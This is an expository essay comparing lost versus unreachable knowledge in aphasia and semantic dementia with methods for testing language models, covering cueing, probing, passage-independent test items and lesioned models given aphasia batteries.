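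LOFTS suggests a way to measure such effects separately in current models. A tester could choose pairs of things from the same category, one common and one rare, and ask identical questions about both. For models whose training text is public, the tester could count how often each thing appears in it instead of relying on people's ratings. In separate sets, the tester could compare typical and atypical things that appear equally often. The foils would matter as much as the items, because a model that can pick out a rare beetle from a bird, a fish and a truck may not be able to tell it from three other beetles.

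Lower accuracy on rare things would not by itself show that a model lacks understanding. Healthy people in the LOFTS study also tended to name less familiar things less accurately, and nobody concludes that they do not understand the things they can name. A patient with semantic dementia has lost knowledge, whereas a model may never have learned much about the beetle. The tester would need to compare the model's drop in accuracy with that of people who know the subject, and check whether the model fails on the same beetle when it has to describe it, recognize it in a picture and say where it lives. If the model can search the web, the tester should also run the test without search, because a model that looks up the beetle may answer every question correctly while having stored almost nothing about it.

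## Telling lost knowledge from knowledge that cannot be reached

Two people with brain damage look at a drawing of a squirrel, and neither can name it. One says "animal", and hearing the first sounds of "squirrel" does not help. The other says "nuts", but then says "squirrel" after hearing the same sounds. The first person has probably lost whatever distinguished a squirrel from other animals, while the second still knows something specific about squirrels.

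Psychologists call the loss of a concept a storage deficit, and the failure to retrieve an intact one an access deficit. The difference matters for treatment because someone who has lost a concept may have to learn it again, while someone who cannot retrieve it may gain more from practice at retrieving it in different ways. In *Training flexible conceptual retrieval in stroke aphasia*, Stampacchia, Hallam and colleagues (2021) tried such practice with 11 stroke patients, who improved on the trained task and on a similar one with pictures.

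### The criteria and their critics

Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice drew the distinction between lost and unreachable knowledge in 1979, in a study of a man known as A.R. He could often say what category a written word belonged to even when he could not read it. Warrington, Shallice and their colleagues later developed signs for telling the two deficits apart.

| Sign | Storage deficit | Access deficit |
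|---|---|---|
| Item consistency | The same items fail each time | Different items fail on different occasions |
| Cues | Help little | Often help a lot |
| Frequency | Common words survive much better than rare ones | Common and rare words fail about equally |
| Priming (presenting a related word first) | Does not help with lost items | Helps |

A patient who has lost a concept should fail every test of it, while one who cannot reach it may succeed on another day or with a hint. Frequent use strengthens stored concepts, so rarely used ones should be lost first. There is no obvious reason why a retrieval problem would spare common words.

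Item consistency needs to be compared with chance. Someone who fails 32 of 64 items at random on each of two days will fail about 16 of the same items on both days. Some items are also harder for everyone, which makes failures look consistent even if the patient has not lost knowledge of those particular items.

Rapp and Caramazza (1993), in *On the distinction between deficits of access and deficits of storage*, objected that the signs rested on intuitions about storage and access rather than a worked-out theory of either. If damage permanently cuts the route to an intact concept, the patient will fail that item every time. A partly damaged concept may be enough for a correct answer one day and not the next. Word frequency could affect retrieval as well as storage, since healthy people also retrieve common words faster. They added that patients do not reliably show all the signs of one deficit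 and none of the other.

Later work supports part of this objection. Rogers and colleagues note that, in simulations, damaging stored concepts and adding noise to their retrieval have similar effects. Both make it harder to tell similar things apart, especially unfamiliar ones, so no single sign can show whether the fault is in the concepts or in their retrieval.

### Equal scores for different reasons

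In the best-known comparison of the two deficits, *Semantic impairment in stroke aphasia versus semantic dementia* (2006), Jefferies and Lambon Ralph gave the same tests to ten people with semantic dementia and ten stroke patients with semantic aphasia, the difficulty in using knowledge as a task requires. The tests included the 64 items that later became the Cambridge Semantic Battery. The two groups did about equally badly. On average, the stroke patients named 21 of the 64 pictures and matched 50 words to pictures, while the patients with semantic dementia named 27 and matched 46.

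Jefferies and Lambon Ralph looked at 24 pairs of tests that called for different kinds of judgment, such as naming and choosing what goes with a camel. In semantic dementia, scores on 23 of the pairs were reliably correlated, so patients who did badly on one test tended to do badly on the other. In semantic aphasia, only two pairs were reliably correlated. With ten patients in a group, a study can easily miss a moderate correlation, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

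NY, a stroke patient, and DC, who had semantic dementia, scored similarly on the picture version of the Camel and Cactus association test (36 and 31 out of 64). NY named 55 of the same 64 things, while DC named 11. DC's failures on the association test fit a loss of knowledge, but NY clearly knew what most of the things were.

Other results supported the same conclusion. Patients with semantic dementia did better on the 20 most familiar items than on the 20 least familiar in all four tasks, while familiarity made no reliable difference to the stroke patients' performance. The stroke patients also made errors like "nuts" for a squirrel, "ice" for a glass and "diesel" for a truck. The patients with semantic dementia made only one such error between them.

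However, the stroke patients did not fit the traditional description of an access deficit, in which patients fail on different items each time. They tended to fail the same Camel and Cactus items whether the test used words or pictures. They failed more often when the relevant connection was harder to see and the wrong options were harder to reject. To choose the cactus, for example, a patient has to ignore what camels eat. Jefferies and Lambon Ralph concluded that these patients had lost semantic control, the ability to select the knowledge relevant to a task.

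Stampacchia and colleagues give an example of this loss. They asked stroke patients to choose an object for a job such as banging a nail into wood. The patients chose correctly 92% of the time when the options included the usual tool, a hammer, but only 62% of the time when they had to choose a substitute, such as a brick. They presumably knew that bricks are hard and heavy, but could not set aside what bricks are normally for.

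If semantic aphasia is a problem of control, people with damaged control should have similar difficulties even if they weren't selected for trouble with meaning. Thompson, Almaghyuli and colleagues (2018), in *The contribution of executive control to semantic cognition*, tested 12 people whose brain injuries had impaired planning and mental flexibility. Cues helped them, wrong cues misled them, and word frequency had little effect, as was also true of 24 people with semantic aphasia.

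A simulation partly meets Rapp and Caramazza's demand for a theory. *Concepts, Control, and Context* (Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph, 2018) describes a neural network that stores what it has learned about words in one component and uses a separate control component to strengthen weak but relevant associations. Damage to the store produced errors like those in semantic dementia, and damage to the control component produced errors like those in semantic aphasia. Lost knowledge and impaired access to knowledge can therefore account for the two patterns, at least in the simulation.

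"Access" can also refer to more than semantic control. *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia* distinguishes problems with semantic control from trouble getting to meaning from a particular kind of input, such as speech. That trouble can leave both stored knowledge and semantic control intact.

### What a cue can show

In the 2006 study, hearing the opening sounds of a word greatly improved the stroke patients' naming and did not help three people with semantic dementia. But those three found the test so hard that they could name almost nothing with or without help. Jefferies, Patterson and Lambon Ralph repeated the comparison in *Deficits of knowledge versus executive control in semantic cognition* (2007), using 30 pictures of more common things. When a patient could not name a picture, the examiner gave the first sound of the word, then the first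 two, and so on.

Six stroke patients named nearly every picture once they had heard all but the last sound of the word. Eight people with semantic dementia also improved with cues, but most still failed on many pictures at that point. When a cue worked, they needed 54% of the word's sounds on average, compared with 40% for the stroke patients. Cues worked more readily for common words. Evidently, a person's concept can be too damaged for them to produce a name unaided but intact enough for them to complete one they have partly heard.

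Some patients with semantic dementia may have trouble reaching knowledge they still have, as well as losing knowledge. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three patients who consistently failed on some items. On items they still knew, they made many more errors when a photograph appeared for 20 milliseconds instead of 300. Slower vision might also explain this, though they had much less trouble reading briefly shown words.

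A person who cannot name a picture even with a cue may still know what it shows. *Motivated semantic control* (Souter, Stampacchia and colleagues, 2022) reports that 16 people with semantic aphasia named an average of 41 out of 64 pictures without cues and 51 with them. One of them, P8, named none, with or without cues. P8 hardly spoke, but scored 61 out of 64 on the picture version of the Camel and Cactus test, well within the healthy range. P8 had therefore lost very little knowledge, although the cued naming test alone would have suggested a complete loss.

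### Priming without explicit understanding

Healthy people recognize a word slightly faster after a related one, such as "nurse" after "doctor". In 1981 William Milberg and Sheila Blumstein used this effect to test people with aphasia, who had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word without having to say anything about its meaning. People with Wernicke's aphasia showed the normal advantage for related words, but they did poorly when asked directly whether two words were related. A later study found a similar pattern with spoken words.

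These patients had therefore kept some information about how words are related, even though they could not use it to answer a question. A test that relied only on explicit judgments would have missed it. But "doctor" and "nurse" often occur together, so the priming could come from a learned link between the two words, without much knowledge of what doctors and nurses do. The priming also did not help the patients follow a conversation. The result is good evidence that they had not lost all word knowledge, but only weak evidence that they understood language in any everyday sense.

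### The semantic storage loss score

Most of this research compares groups, but a clinician needs to know how much one person has lost. In *The semantic storage loss score*, Roncero, Nikelski and colleagues (2020) combined three of the ideas above into a score between 0 and 1, where a lower score means greater loss. They tested it on 28 people with primary progressive aphasia, a disease that gradually damages language before other abilities. Five had the semantic form, which largely corresponds to semantic dementia.

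Suppose a woman names 40 of the 64 pictures in the Cambridge battery and misses 24. The examiner gives her the first two sounds of each missed name, and she can then name 6 of them. Her cueing score is 6/24, or 0.25. The examiner then says the other 18 names, and she points to the right picture for 9 of them, so her pointing score is 9/18, or 0.50.

The third component compares her naming with her general mental ability, measured by the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short 30-point test of memory, attention and orientation. The formula is

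naming share / (naming share + MMSE share).

She named 40 of the 64 pictures (0.625). If she scores 25 out of 30 on the MMSE (0.833), the third component is 0.625 / (0.625 + 0.833) = 0.43. This component falls below 0.5 when naming is worse than general ability, as one would expect if she had lost knowledge of things but could still think well. Her final score is then the average of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.43, which is 0.39.

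Roncero and colleagues describe the pointing score in two ways. In their methods section, they divide by all the missed names, but elsewhere they divide by only those that a cue did not recover. The published scores of at least three patients fit only the methods version. Under that version, if the woman could also point to the 6 things she named with a cue, her pointing score would be 15/24 and her final score 0.43. A clinic that uses the score should use one version consistently.

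The people with the semantic form averaged 0.29. The 11 with the nonfluent form, which mainly affects grammar and articulation, averaged 0.69, and the 12 with the logopenic form, which mainly affects finding and repeating words, averaged 0.51. Roncero and colleagues also measured how much sugar each part of the brain used, since damaged tissue uses less. People with lower scores tended to use less sugar in the front of the temporal lobes, with correlations of 0.78 on the left and 0.73 on the right. The scores did not reliably predict sugar use in a frontal area involved in planning and control, but the MMSE did.

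The correlations are strong for a test that takes about an hour, but the full formula may be more complicated than necessary. Across all patients, the average of the cueing and pointing scores did just as well (0.80 and 0.73), and the cueing score alone came close (0.76 and 0.68). The MMSE component seemed to help among the 12 people with the logopenic form, but that is too few people to be confident.

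Because of that component, the woman's final score would also rise from 0.39 to 0.50 if her MMSE score fell from 25 to 6 and nothing else changed, although she would know no more about the pictures. This could happen, because one patient in the study named 40 pictures and scored 6 on the MMSE.

The scans show that the score tracks damage in the area where, according to the hub account, concepts are stored. Snowden and colleagues dispute that account, so the scans do not independently confirm that the concepts are gone.

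### Failures that a different question removes

Language models can also fail a question when they have what they need to answer it. Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that trivial changes to a prompt, such as different spacing or punctuation, could change the accuracy of one model in Meta's Llama 2 family by up to 76 percentage points. A drop in accuracy after such a change is not evidence that the model lost knowledge. Newer models are generally less sensitive to these changes, but a test that uses only one wording can still underestimate what a model can do.

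Time to work through the problem can matter even more. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic word problems, and a GPT-3 model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, even though the phrase contains no information about the answers. Souter and colleagues found a similar effect when they offered their patients points for correct answers. A larger reward improved the patients' choices without indicating which words went together.

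Worked examples in the prompt are harder to interpret, because they might teach the task. Sewon Min and colleagues tested this in 2022 by replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones. Performance barely fell for most of the models, so the examples had mainly shown the models what kind of answer to give. Later work found that larger models were more influenced by the answers and often followed examples that were deliberately wrong. So a tester can't assume that examples only clarify the task.

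In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied how the demands of a test affect models' performance. A tester can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. Only the first method requires the model to understand an instruction and report a judgment. The second resembles Milberg and Blumstein's task, which did not require patients to say which words were related. Hu and Frank found that models did worse on the more demanding versions of several tasks, and that the gap was largest for small models with little training. Comparing a small and a large model on the demanding version alone would therefore exaggerate the difference in what they had learned.

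A comparable effect occurs when models recall facts. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity child of a given parent only 33% of the time. A model that names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother has stored the connection, even if it cannot name her son.

Nitay Calderon and colleagues studied this distinction in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They questioned 13 models about the same facts in several ways, then classified each fact by whether the model had stored it and whether the model could recall it directly, only after reasoning, or not at all. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, so most of their errors were failures of recall. Letting models reason before answering corrected many of these failures.

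Recall failures were more common for rare facts and reversed questions. By Warrington and Shallice's criteria, a large effect of frequency points to lost storage. In these models, the effect appeared among facts that were still stored, which supports Rapp and Caramazza's objection. A model that fails a question about a rare beetle may have learned about the beetle but be unable to retrieve that knowledge.

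### Correct information inside a model that answers wrongly

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside a model without relying on its answers. They usually train a probe, a small program that reads some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers the model computes as it processes text. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues gave three openly available models factual questions with correct and incorrect answers, and measured how often a probe rated a correct answer above an incorrect one. For comparison, they rated the same answers by methods that used only the model's output, such as the probability it gave to each answer.

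On average, the probe revealed about 40% more knowledge than the output did. For some questions, it rated the correct answer above all the others, yet the model did not produce that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The probe was given the possible answers, while the model had to write its own, much like the patient who cannot name a camel but can point to one. This difference does not explain the 40% gap, however, because the output methods rated the same options as the probe.

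In a 2025 study of models that answer questions about pictures, Stephanie Fu and colleagues found a similar gap. They compared whole models with their visual components, which turn pictures into numbers. On tasks such as judging which of two points was closer, the visual component's information was good enough for high scores, but the whole models often did little better than chance. The part that wrote the answer did not use the information well.

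A successful probe does not show that the model could ever use the information the probe found. The probe may also have learned the task itself. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 training an identical probe on arbitrary labels. If the second probe learns those almost as well, the first probe's success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

A stronger test is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its answers change. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to find a pattern associated with true statements, then strengthened it while the model answered questions that invite common misconceptions. The truthfulness score of one model, Alpaca, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. They made the same adjustment for every question, so it could not have contained the individual answers, and at least some of the information must already have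 been in the model.

### Hints that supply the answer

A cue may give away the answer. When an examiner says "cam" to a patient looking at a picture of a camel, the sounds alone leave only a few likely words. Jefferies and colleagues point out that someone who gets nothing from the picture could just as well say "camera". A correct answer after a long cue is therefore much weaker evidence that the patient knows what a camel is than a correct answer after a single sound.

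The simplest control is to give the hint without the question. Suppose a model fails 40 questions, then gets 20 of them right when the tester adds the first three letters of each answer. The tester then gives it only the letters and the type of answer, such as "a city beginning with Can", and it gets 12 right. The model may have guessed as many as 12 of the 20 recovered answers from the hint alone. If it had got none right without the questions, the 20 recovered answers would be much stronger evidence of stored knowledge.

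It also helps to separate hints that explain the question from hints that point to the answer. *The role of the right hemisphere in semantic control* describes a test in which patients see "cat", "attacks" and "paw" and have to choose "scratch". A cue such as "aggressive" brings out the relevant side of cats, while one such as "scrape" leads almost directly to the answer. Telling a model that a riddle's wording is deliberate explains the question, and telling it to pay attention to the surgeon's sex is closer to pointing to the answer.

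Souter and colleagues also tested misleading hints. They asked patients to choose a word related to "bank", sometimes after a sentence. "I went to see the bank manager" helps with the financial meaning, while "The bank was slippery" leads away from it. For less common meanings, patients averaged 16.8 out of 30 without a sentence, 21.9 after a helpful one and 15.2 after a misleading one. For common meanings, a misleading sentence lowered the average from 24.4 to 18.9, so patients partly followed the cue whether or not it was right.

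A tester can do the same with a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. If she asks "Isn't it Canberra?" and the model agrees, it may have retrieved the fact or may just be agreeing with her. To find out which, she can ask "Isn't it Melbourne?" in a separate conversation. If the model accepts Melbourne too, its agreement on Canberra is not evidence that it had stored the fact. If it rejects Melbourne and gives Canberra without having seen the name in that conversation, this shows that it had stored the fact but failed to retrieve it the first time.

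## Reading tests that can be passed without reading the passage

Researchers can check whether a reading test requires reading the passage by giving people the questions without it. In 1986 Linda Nicholas, Donald MacLennan and Robert Brookshire did this with the paragraph-reading items of five aphasia tests, including the Western Aphasia Battery. They tested adults with aphasia and adults without brain damage. On more than half of the items, significantly more people in each group answered correctly than would have by guessing. The researchers concluded that the tests did not validly measure how well people with aphasia understand printed passages.

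A test might give a patient a paragraph about a sick cow, then ask him to complete "The farmer sent for the..." with "baker", "vet", "pilot" or "tailor". Anyone who can read that line will probably choose "vet", even without the paragraph. A clinician who takes the answer as evidence that the patient read the paragraph may tell the patient's family that he can manage his own letters from the bank.

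### Passage dependency

Passage dependency is the degree to which answering a question correctly requires information from the passage. Rubinsky, Brady and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the validity of multiple‐choice questions for RAPP story comprehension*, note that it can be lower when the reader already knows the answer, finds it in another question, or reaches it by ruling out implausible options. They examined questions written for a computerized listening test, using 40 young adults without language impairments. Half heard 12 stories and answered ten questions about each, and the other half answered the same questions without hearing the stories.

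The problem was known in schools long before 1986. *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension Component* (Liang, 2019) traces research on it back to the 1930s. In the largest study Liang describes, J. Jaap Tuinman gave five standard reading tests to 9,451 children in grades 4 to 6. Guessing would have given 25% correct, but children without the passages averaged between 32% and 50%, depending on the test.

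Questions that can be answered without the passage can hide a reading disability, and the more of them a test contains, the smaller the disability will look. Janice Keenan and Rebecca Betjemann reported in 2006 that undergraduates who had not read the passages did better than chance on 86% of the questions in the Gray Oral Reading Test. Children with a reading disability did worse than other children only on the questions that required the passage.

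### Correcting a score

Suppose a reading test has 20 questions with four options each, and a patient gets 14 right, or 70%. The usual correction for guessing subtracts the 25% expected by chance and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

(70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 60%.

But suppose also that people who have never seen the passages get 50% right. The passage can then account only for what lies above 50%:

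(70 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 40%.

A second patient gets 10 of the 20 questions right. Someone guessing at random would do that well only about once in 70 attempts, so this patient is not guessing. But people who never saw the passages also average 10, so the second correction gives 0%. Comparing the patient only with chance would have shown that something helped with the answers, but not whether it was the passages.

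The correction assumes that the patient could answer as many questions without the passage as the comparison group could. But a patient with aphasia may have more trouble reading the questions. If people with aphasia average 40% without the passages, the first patient's corrected score rises to 50%. It therefore helps to test both groups without the passages, as Nicholas and her colleagues did.

Chance is also a poor standard for judging a single question. Fred Pyrczak's index, from 1972, subtracts the proportion of people who answer correctly without the passage from the proportion expected by guessing. Tuinman objected that this ignores how people do when they have the passage. He proposed the passage dependence index:

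1 − (proportion correct without the passage / proportion correct with it).

If 40% of people answer each of two questions correctly without the passage, both questions score 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15 on Pyrczak's index. If 90% then answer the first correctly with the passage and 44% the second, Tuinman's index is 0.56 for the first and 0.09 for the second, because the passage helps much more with the first. Tuinman's index also identifies questions that are too hard. If 25% of people answer a question correctly without the passage and 27% with it, the question passes the comparison with chance but measures almost nothing about reading.

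### How later tests changed

Levy, Hoover and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Syntactic Complexity, Semantic Reversibility, and Explicitness on Discourse Comprehension*, built Tuinman's check into a new listening test for people with aphasia. They asked 19 healthy people each question before and after the passage, and every question had an index above 0.60. This is a strict standard, because healthy people in the main study answered about 78% of the questions correctly, and at that rate a question that people could only guess at without the passage would have an index of only 0.68.

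The 19 people's second scores may still be somewhat inflated, because they had already seen each question when they heard the passage and so knew what to listen for. Rubinsky and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups, although such groups might differ in what they already know.

Older tests of story comprehension used sentences that a listener could work out from the meanings of the words alone. Studies with such sentences found that people with aphasia who had trouble with grammar in single sentences could still follow a story. The new test also included reversible sentences, such as "The boy was hugged by the man", with nothing in the story to suggest who hugged whom. The 38 people with aphasia correctly answered 64% of the questions about predictable sentences, but only 51% of those about reversible ones. The 30 healthy people scored 79% and 77%. The choice of sentences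 probably explains much of the earlier result.

Another remedy is to remove the answer options. PAR, which sells the fifth edition of the Gray Oral Reading Test, says the test's questions were completely rewritten in an open-ended format that ensures they depend on the passage. This format removes the clues in wrong answer options, but children may still use what they already know about the subject. In a 2017 study that Liang reviews, undergraduates without the passages answered open-ended questions from another reading test more accurately than the researchers expected from chance.

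It is less clear how much the older aphasia tests improved. Nicholas and her colleagues checked five, including the Reading Comprehension Battery for Aphasia. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital, cites their paper in its guide to the test, *Reading Comprehension Battery for Aphasia*, and reports finding no validity data for the second edition. The second edition may not have the same fault, but clinicians have little evidence that it doesn't.

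### Models that answer from half of a question

Language researchers had a similar surprise with natural language inference datasets in 2018. Each item has two sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To build one large dataset, workers read picture captions and wrote a sentence of each kind for each caption. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-based program to classify the workers' sentences without seeing the captions. It classified 67% of them correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. Workers had often used words like "nobody" and "no" when asked for a contradiction, so the program could use these words as clues.

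Large language models can do something similar without being trained on the dataset. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave four models the answer options from three well-known multiple-choice tests without the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter, by up to 33 percentage points.

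Liang describes an experiment in which Jörn Sparfeldt and colleagues gave 764 fourth graders an international reading test. With the questions but no text, the children beat chance on an informational text but not on two stories. With only the answer options, they never beat chance. The comparison with the models is loose because the models took different and mostly harder tests. But it suggests that a test designer who checks a test only on people can miss clues that a model can use.

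Nikhil Chandak and colleagues showed in 2025 that the problem extends to newer exams. They trained a small model to choose the right option without being shown the question, and it did far better than chance on several popular tests. They recommend having models write their own answers, which another model compares with the correct one. The Gray Oral Reading Test's open-ended questions are much the same remedy.

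Questions about pictures can have the same flaw. Most people can answer "What color is the banana?" without looking. In 2024 Lin Chen and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Pro answered 42.9% of the questions correctly on MMMU, a college-level exam with pictures, without being given any of the pictures. A revised version, MMMU-Pro, leaves out questions that text-only models could answer and has as many as ten options per question instead of four.

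The problem persisted in 2026, when Mohammad Asadi and colleagues published *Mirage*. They removed the images from general and medical tests without telling the models. Leading models often described the missing images in detail, including signs of disease, and still scored highly. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and it ranked first on a standard test of reading them. A fluent description of an X-ray is therefore weak evidence that a model has examined it, even when the diagnosis is right.

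Scores fell markedly when the researchers told the models that there was no image and asked them to guess. A model's score without the input therefore depends partly on the instructions, so testers who use it as a baseline should report whether they told the model that the input was missing. They should also measure the baseline again for newer models, which have learned more facts and are better at guessing what a question is about, and so may answer more of the questions without the pictures.

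### Poor tests or good inferences

Researchers disagree about what it means to answer reading questions correctly without the passage, and the disagreement began with studies of students. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) found that undergraduates scored well above chance on reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, when the passages were missing. Students who did well without the passages also tended to have high verbal scores on the real exam. The researchers concluded that the reading section substantially measured things unrelated to reading comprehension.

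Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked able students from eight secondary schools how they had answered the questions without reading the passages. The students most often chose answers that were consistent with the other questions, or used all the questions and answers to reconstruct the passage's main theme. These strategies also worked better than the others. A student who can work out a missing passage's theme this way has read the questions closely and reasoned about them, and both are part of reading well. Later studies of the same exam reached different conclusions about how much of the students' success came from such reasoning and how much from what they already knew.

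Balepur and colleagues raise the same possibility for language models. Suppose a model sees only the options "whale", "shark", "tuna" and "salmon". It may choose "whale" because the odd one out is often the right answer, which is a weakness of the test. Or it may work out that the question was probably "Which of these is a mammal?" and answer that, which takes knowledge of animals and some reasoning about what an examiner would ask.

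Either way, a correct answer does not show that the model can understand the question, which it never saw. Likewise, the students' correct answers do not show that they can understand the missing passages. If the success comes from a weakness in the test, the designer should rewrite the items, but if it comes from inference, that ability might be worth measuring in its own right.

A simple program can help tell them apart. Gururangan and colleagues' program worked from words and short phrases and could not have reasoned about a missing caption, so its success must have come from patterns in the workers' sentences. In 2025, Ellis Brown and colleagues proposed a more thorough version for tests with images and video. The designer trains a model on the text of most of the questions, with their answers but without the images, and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the wording and the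 usual answers give too much away, and the designer can remove the most predictable questions.

A tester can check for inference by asking the model to write the missing question. Balepur and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that models could sometimes infer a relevant question from the answer options, and occasionally one that matched the original. They also found no strong evidence that memorized test items alone explained the models' success. However, a model that can reconstruct a question when asked may not do so when it is choosing an option.

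Models that write out their reasoning provide more direct evidence. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), Balepur and colleagues gave such models only the answer options and examined what they wrote before answering. The models often tried to infer the missing question, and the researchers argued that success with partial input is not always a flaw. Written reasoning can leave out what determined an answer, so they also tested whether it was faithful, and it passed. This is good evidence that inferring the question accounts for some of the successes, but clues in the options may account for others.

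### What a model does when it has the question

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one. To find out, the tester keeps the options and changes the question. With the four animals, the tester asks "Which of these is a mammal?" (whale) and, separately, "Which of these has a skeleton made of cartilage?" (shark). A model that relies on the options alone will give the same answer both times, so the tester scores the questions as a pair, like the yes-or-no questions for patients.

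In 2024, Balepur and Rachel Rudinger used this principle to assemble 820 questions from existing tests of everyday knowledge. They gave 12 models both the questions and the options, and found no sign that the models relied on the options alone. Neha Srikanth and Rudinger had reached a similar conclusion about inference datasets in 2022. A model trained on a dataset with many clues to the answer in the second sentence still changed its answers appropriately when they edited the first. A high score without the input shows that a test can be passed without understanding the input, but not that a particular model passed it that way.

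A test can also mislead when people fail it without the passage. Shi Feng and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a dataset may contain clues that appear only when its parts are combined. Suppose the right answer always repeats an unusual word from the passage and the wrong answers never do. People without the passage could only guess, so the question would seem to depend heavily on it. But people with the passage could find the answer by matching words, without understanding a sentence. Levy and colleagues guarded against this by using only people and events from the passage in all four options. For a reversible sentence, the listener then had to know who did what to whom.

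## Aphasia tests given to language models

Some researchers give language models an aphasia test or a close adaptation of one. In most of these studies, they first damage the model by deleting or altering some of its weights, then check whether its language breaks down as a patient's does. They call the first step lesioning, after the medical word for an area of damaged tissue. Earlier researchers lesioned small networks that they had built to model semantic dementia, whereas the newer studies lesion general-purpose language models.

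### The Text Aphasia Battery

An ordinary aphasia battery does not suit a program that only reads and writes, because the examiner listens for slurred sounds, shows objects and asks the patient to point. In *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025) adapted a short clinical test, the Quick Aphasia Battery, to use only text. Speech-language pathologists, who assess and treat aphasia, helped design the TAB, which has four subtests of five items each.

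| Subtest | Sample item | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Connected text | "Tell me about the best trip you ever took" | Three to five sentences without symptoms of aphasia |
| Word comprehension | "Which one is an animal with a mane?", with a choice of lion, giraffe, drum, violin, boot and boat | "Lion" |
| Sentence comprehension | "Are witnesses questioned by police?" | "Yes" |
| Repetition | "The ambitious journalist discovered where we'd be going." | An exact copy, including capitals and punctuation |

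In the first subtest, a rater marks each of 19 symptoms as present or absent. The symptoms include word-finding difficulty, empty speech ("stuff and things"), invented words, missing grammatical endings, getting stuck on a phrase, and wandering off topic. They come from a clinical scale with 27 features. A rater cannot judge some of those features, such as slow speech, from text.

None of the 19 symptoms concerns whether the text is true. A language model has never taken a trip, so it has to invent an answer to the first prompt, and an account of a week in Lisbon would get full marks. This is reasonable in a test for language impairment, but it means the subtest cannot show whether a model's text is factually accurate.

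The comprehension items also allow some of the shortcuts that older clinical tests were designed to block. The battery includes "Are babies watched by babysitters?" but not "Are babysitters watched by babies?", so a model can correctly answer yes from the main words alone. Three of the five correct answers are yes, so a model that always answers yes scores 60%. In the question about the mane, the lion and the giraffe are the only animals among the choices, so a model that could only identify the animals and guess between them would be right about half the time.

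A simple program can score three of the subtests, but scoring the first requires judgment. Roll and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to score it and checked the model's scores against ratings by five clinicians. The clinicians rated 561 texts, 306 from people with aphasia and 255 from damaged language models. Two or three clinicians rated each of 82 texts so that the researchers could measure how well the clinicians agreed.

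Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The clinicians agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.286, and Gemini agreed with their majority verdict at a kappa of 0.255. If two clinicians each marked a symptom in 34% of texts, they would agree on about 55% of the texts by chance (0.34² + 0.66²). A kappa of 0.286 would mean they agreed on about 68%.

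These averages give more weight to common symptoms. When every symptom counted equally, Gemini's kappa rose to 0.794 and the clinicians' fell to 0.061. Some symptoms never occurred in the 82 texts. Gemini got a perfect score on each of these for never reporting it, while the clinicians got no credit. Roll and colleagues rightly treat the weighted figures as the main result. Gemini may be about as reliable as the clinicians, but neither is very reliable. Roll and colleagues suggest that symptoms are hard to judge without hearing intonation or seeing gestures. A symptom marked in a single text is therefore weak evidence. Averages over thousands of texts are more useful, as long as the scorer treats transcribed speech and model output the same way.

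### Why easy items suit damaged models

Easy items are useful for detecting damage because nearly every intact system passes them. A model that could copy "catastrophe" before a lesion and writes "catastroph" afterward has clearly lost something. For the same reason, the items are nearly useless for comparing intact models. Two current chatbots should both get all 15 comprehension and repetition items right, even if one understands difficult text much better than the other. Token Test scores are similarly poor at distinguishing healthy people from one another.

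A model is unlikely to get a full score by guessing. If it chose at random, it would get all five word questions right about once in 7,800 attempts and all five yes-or-no questions right about once in 32. Roll and colleagues acknowledge the ceiling effect and plan to add harder foils and more kinds of sentence, and to balance yes and no answers better.

A damaged model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the damage. A model that has only been pretrained may continue a prompt instead of following it. If it responds to "Please repeat exactly: house" with more instructions of the same kind, that doesn't show that it has trouble with the word "house". Testers therefore need the same model's scores from before and after the damage.

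### Damage aimed at known types of aphasia

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to produce Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia by damaging parts of two related language models. One, OLMoE, has 64 small subnetworks called experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight of the 64 for each token. The other, OLMo, has no such divisions, so the researchers damaged individual units inside its layers.

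The researchers chose which parts of each model to damage by training one copy on 313 speech samples from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's, and recording which parts contributed most to this training. They then overwrote the highest-ranked parts of the original model with random weights, up to 2% of the total, or about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts. They gave the damaged models the items of the Western Aphasia Battery that work as text and calculated an Aphasia Quotient.

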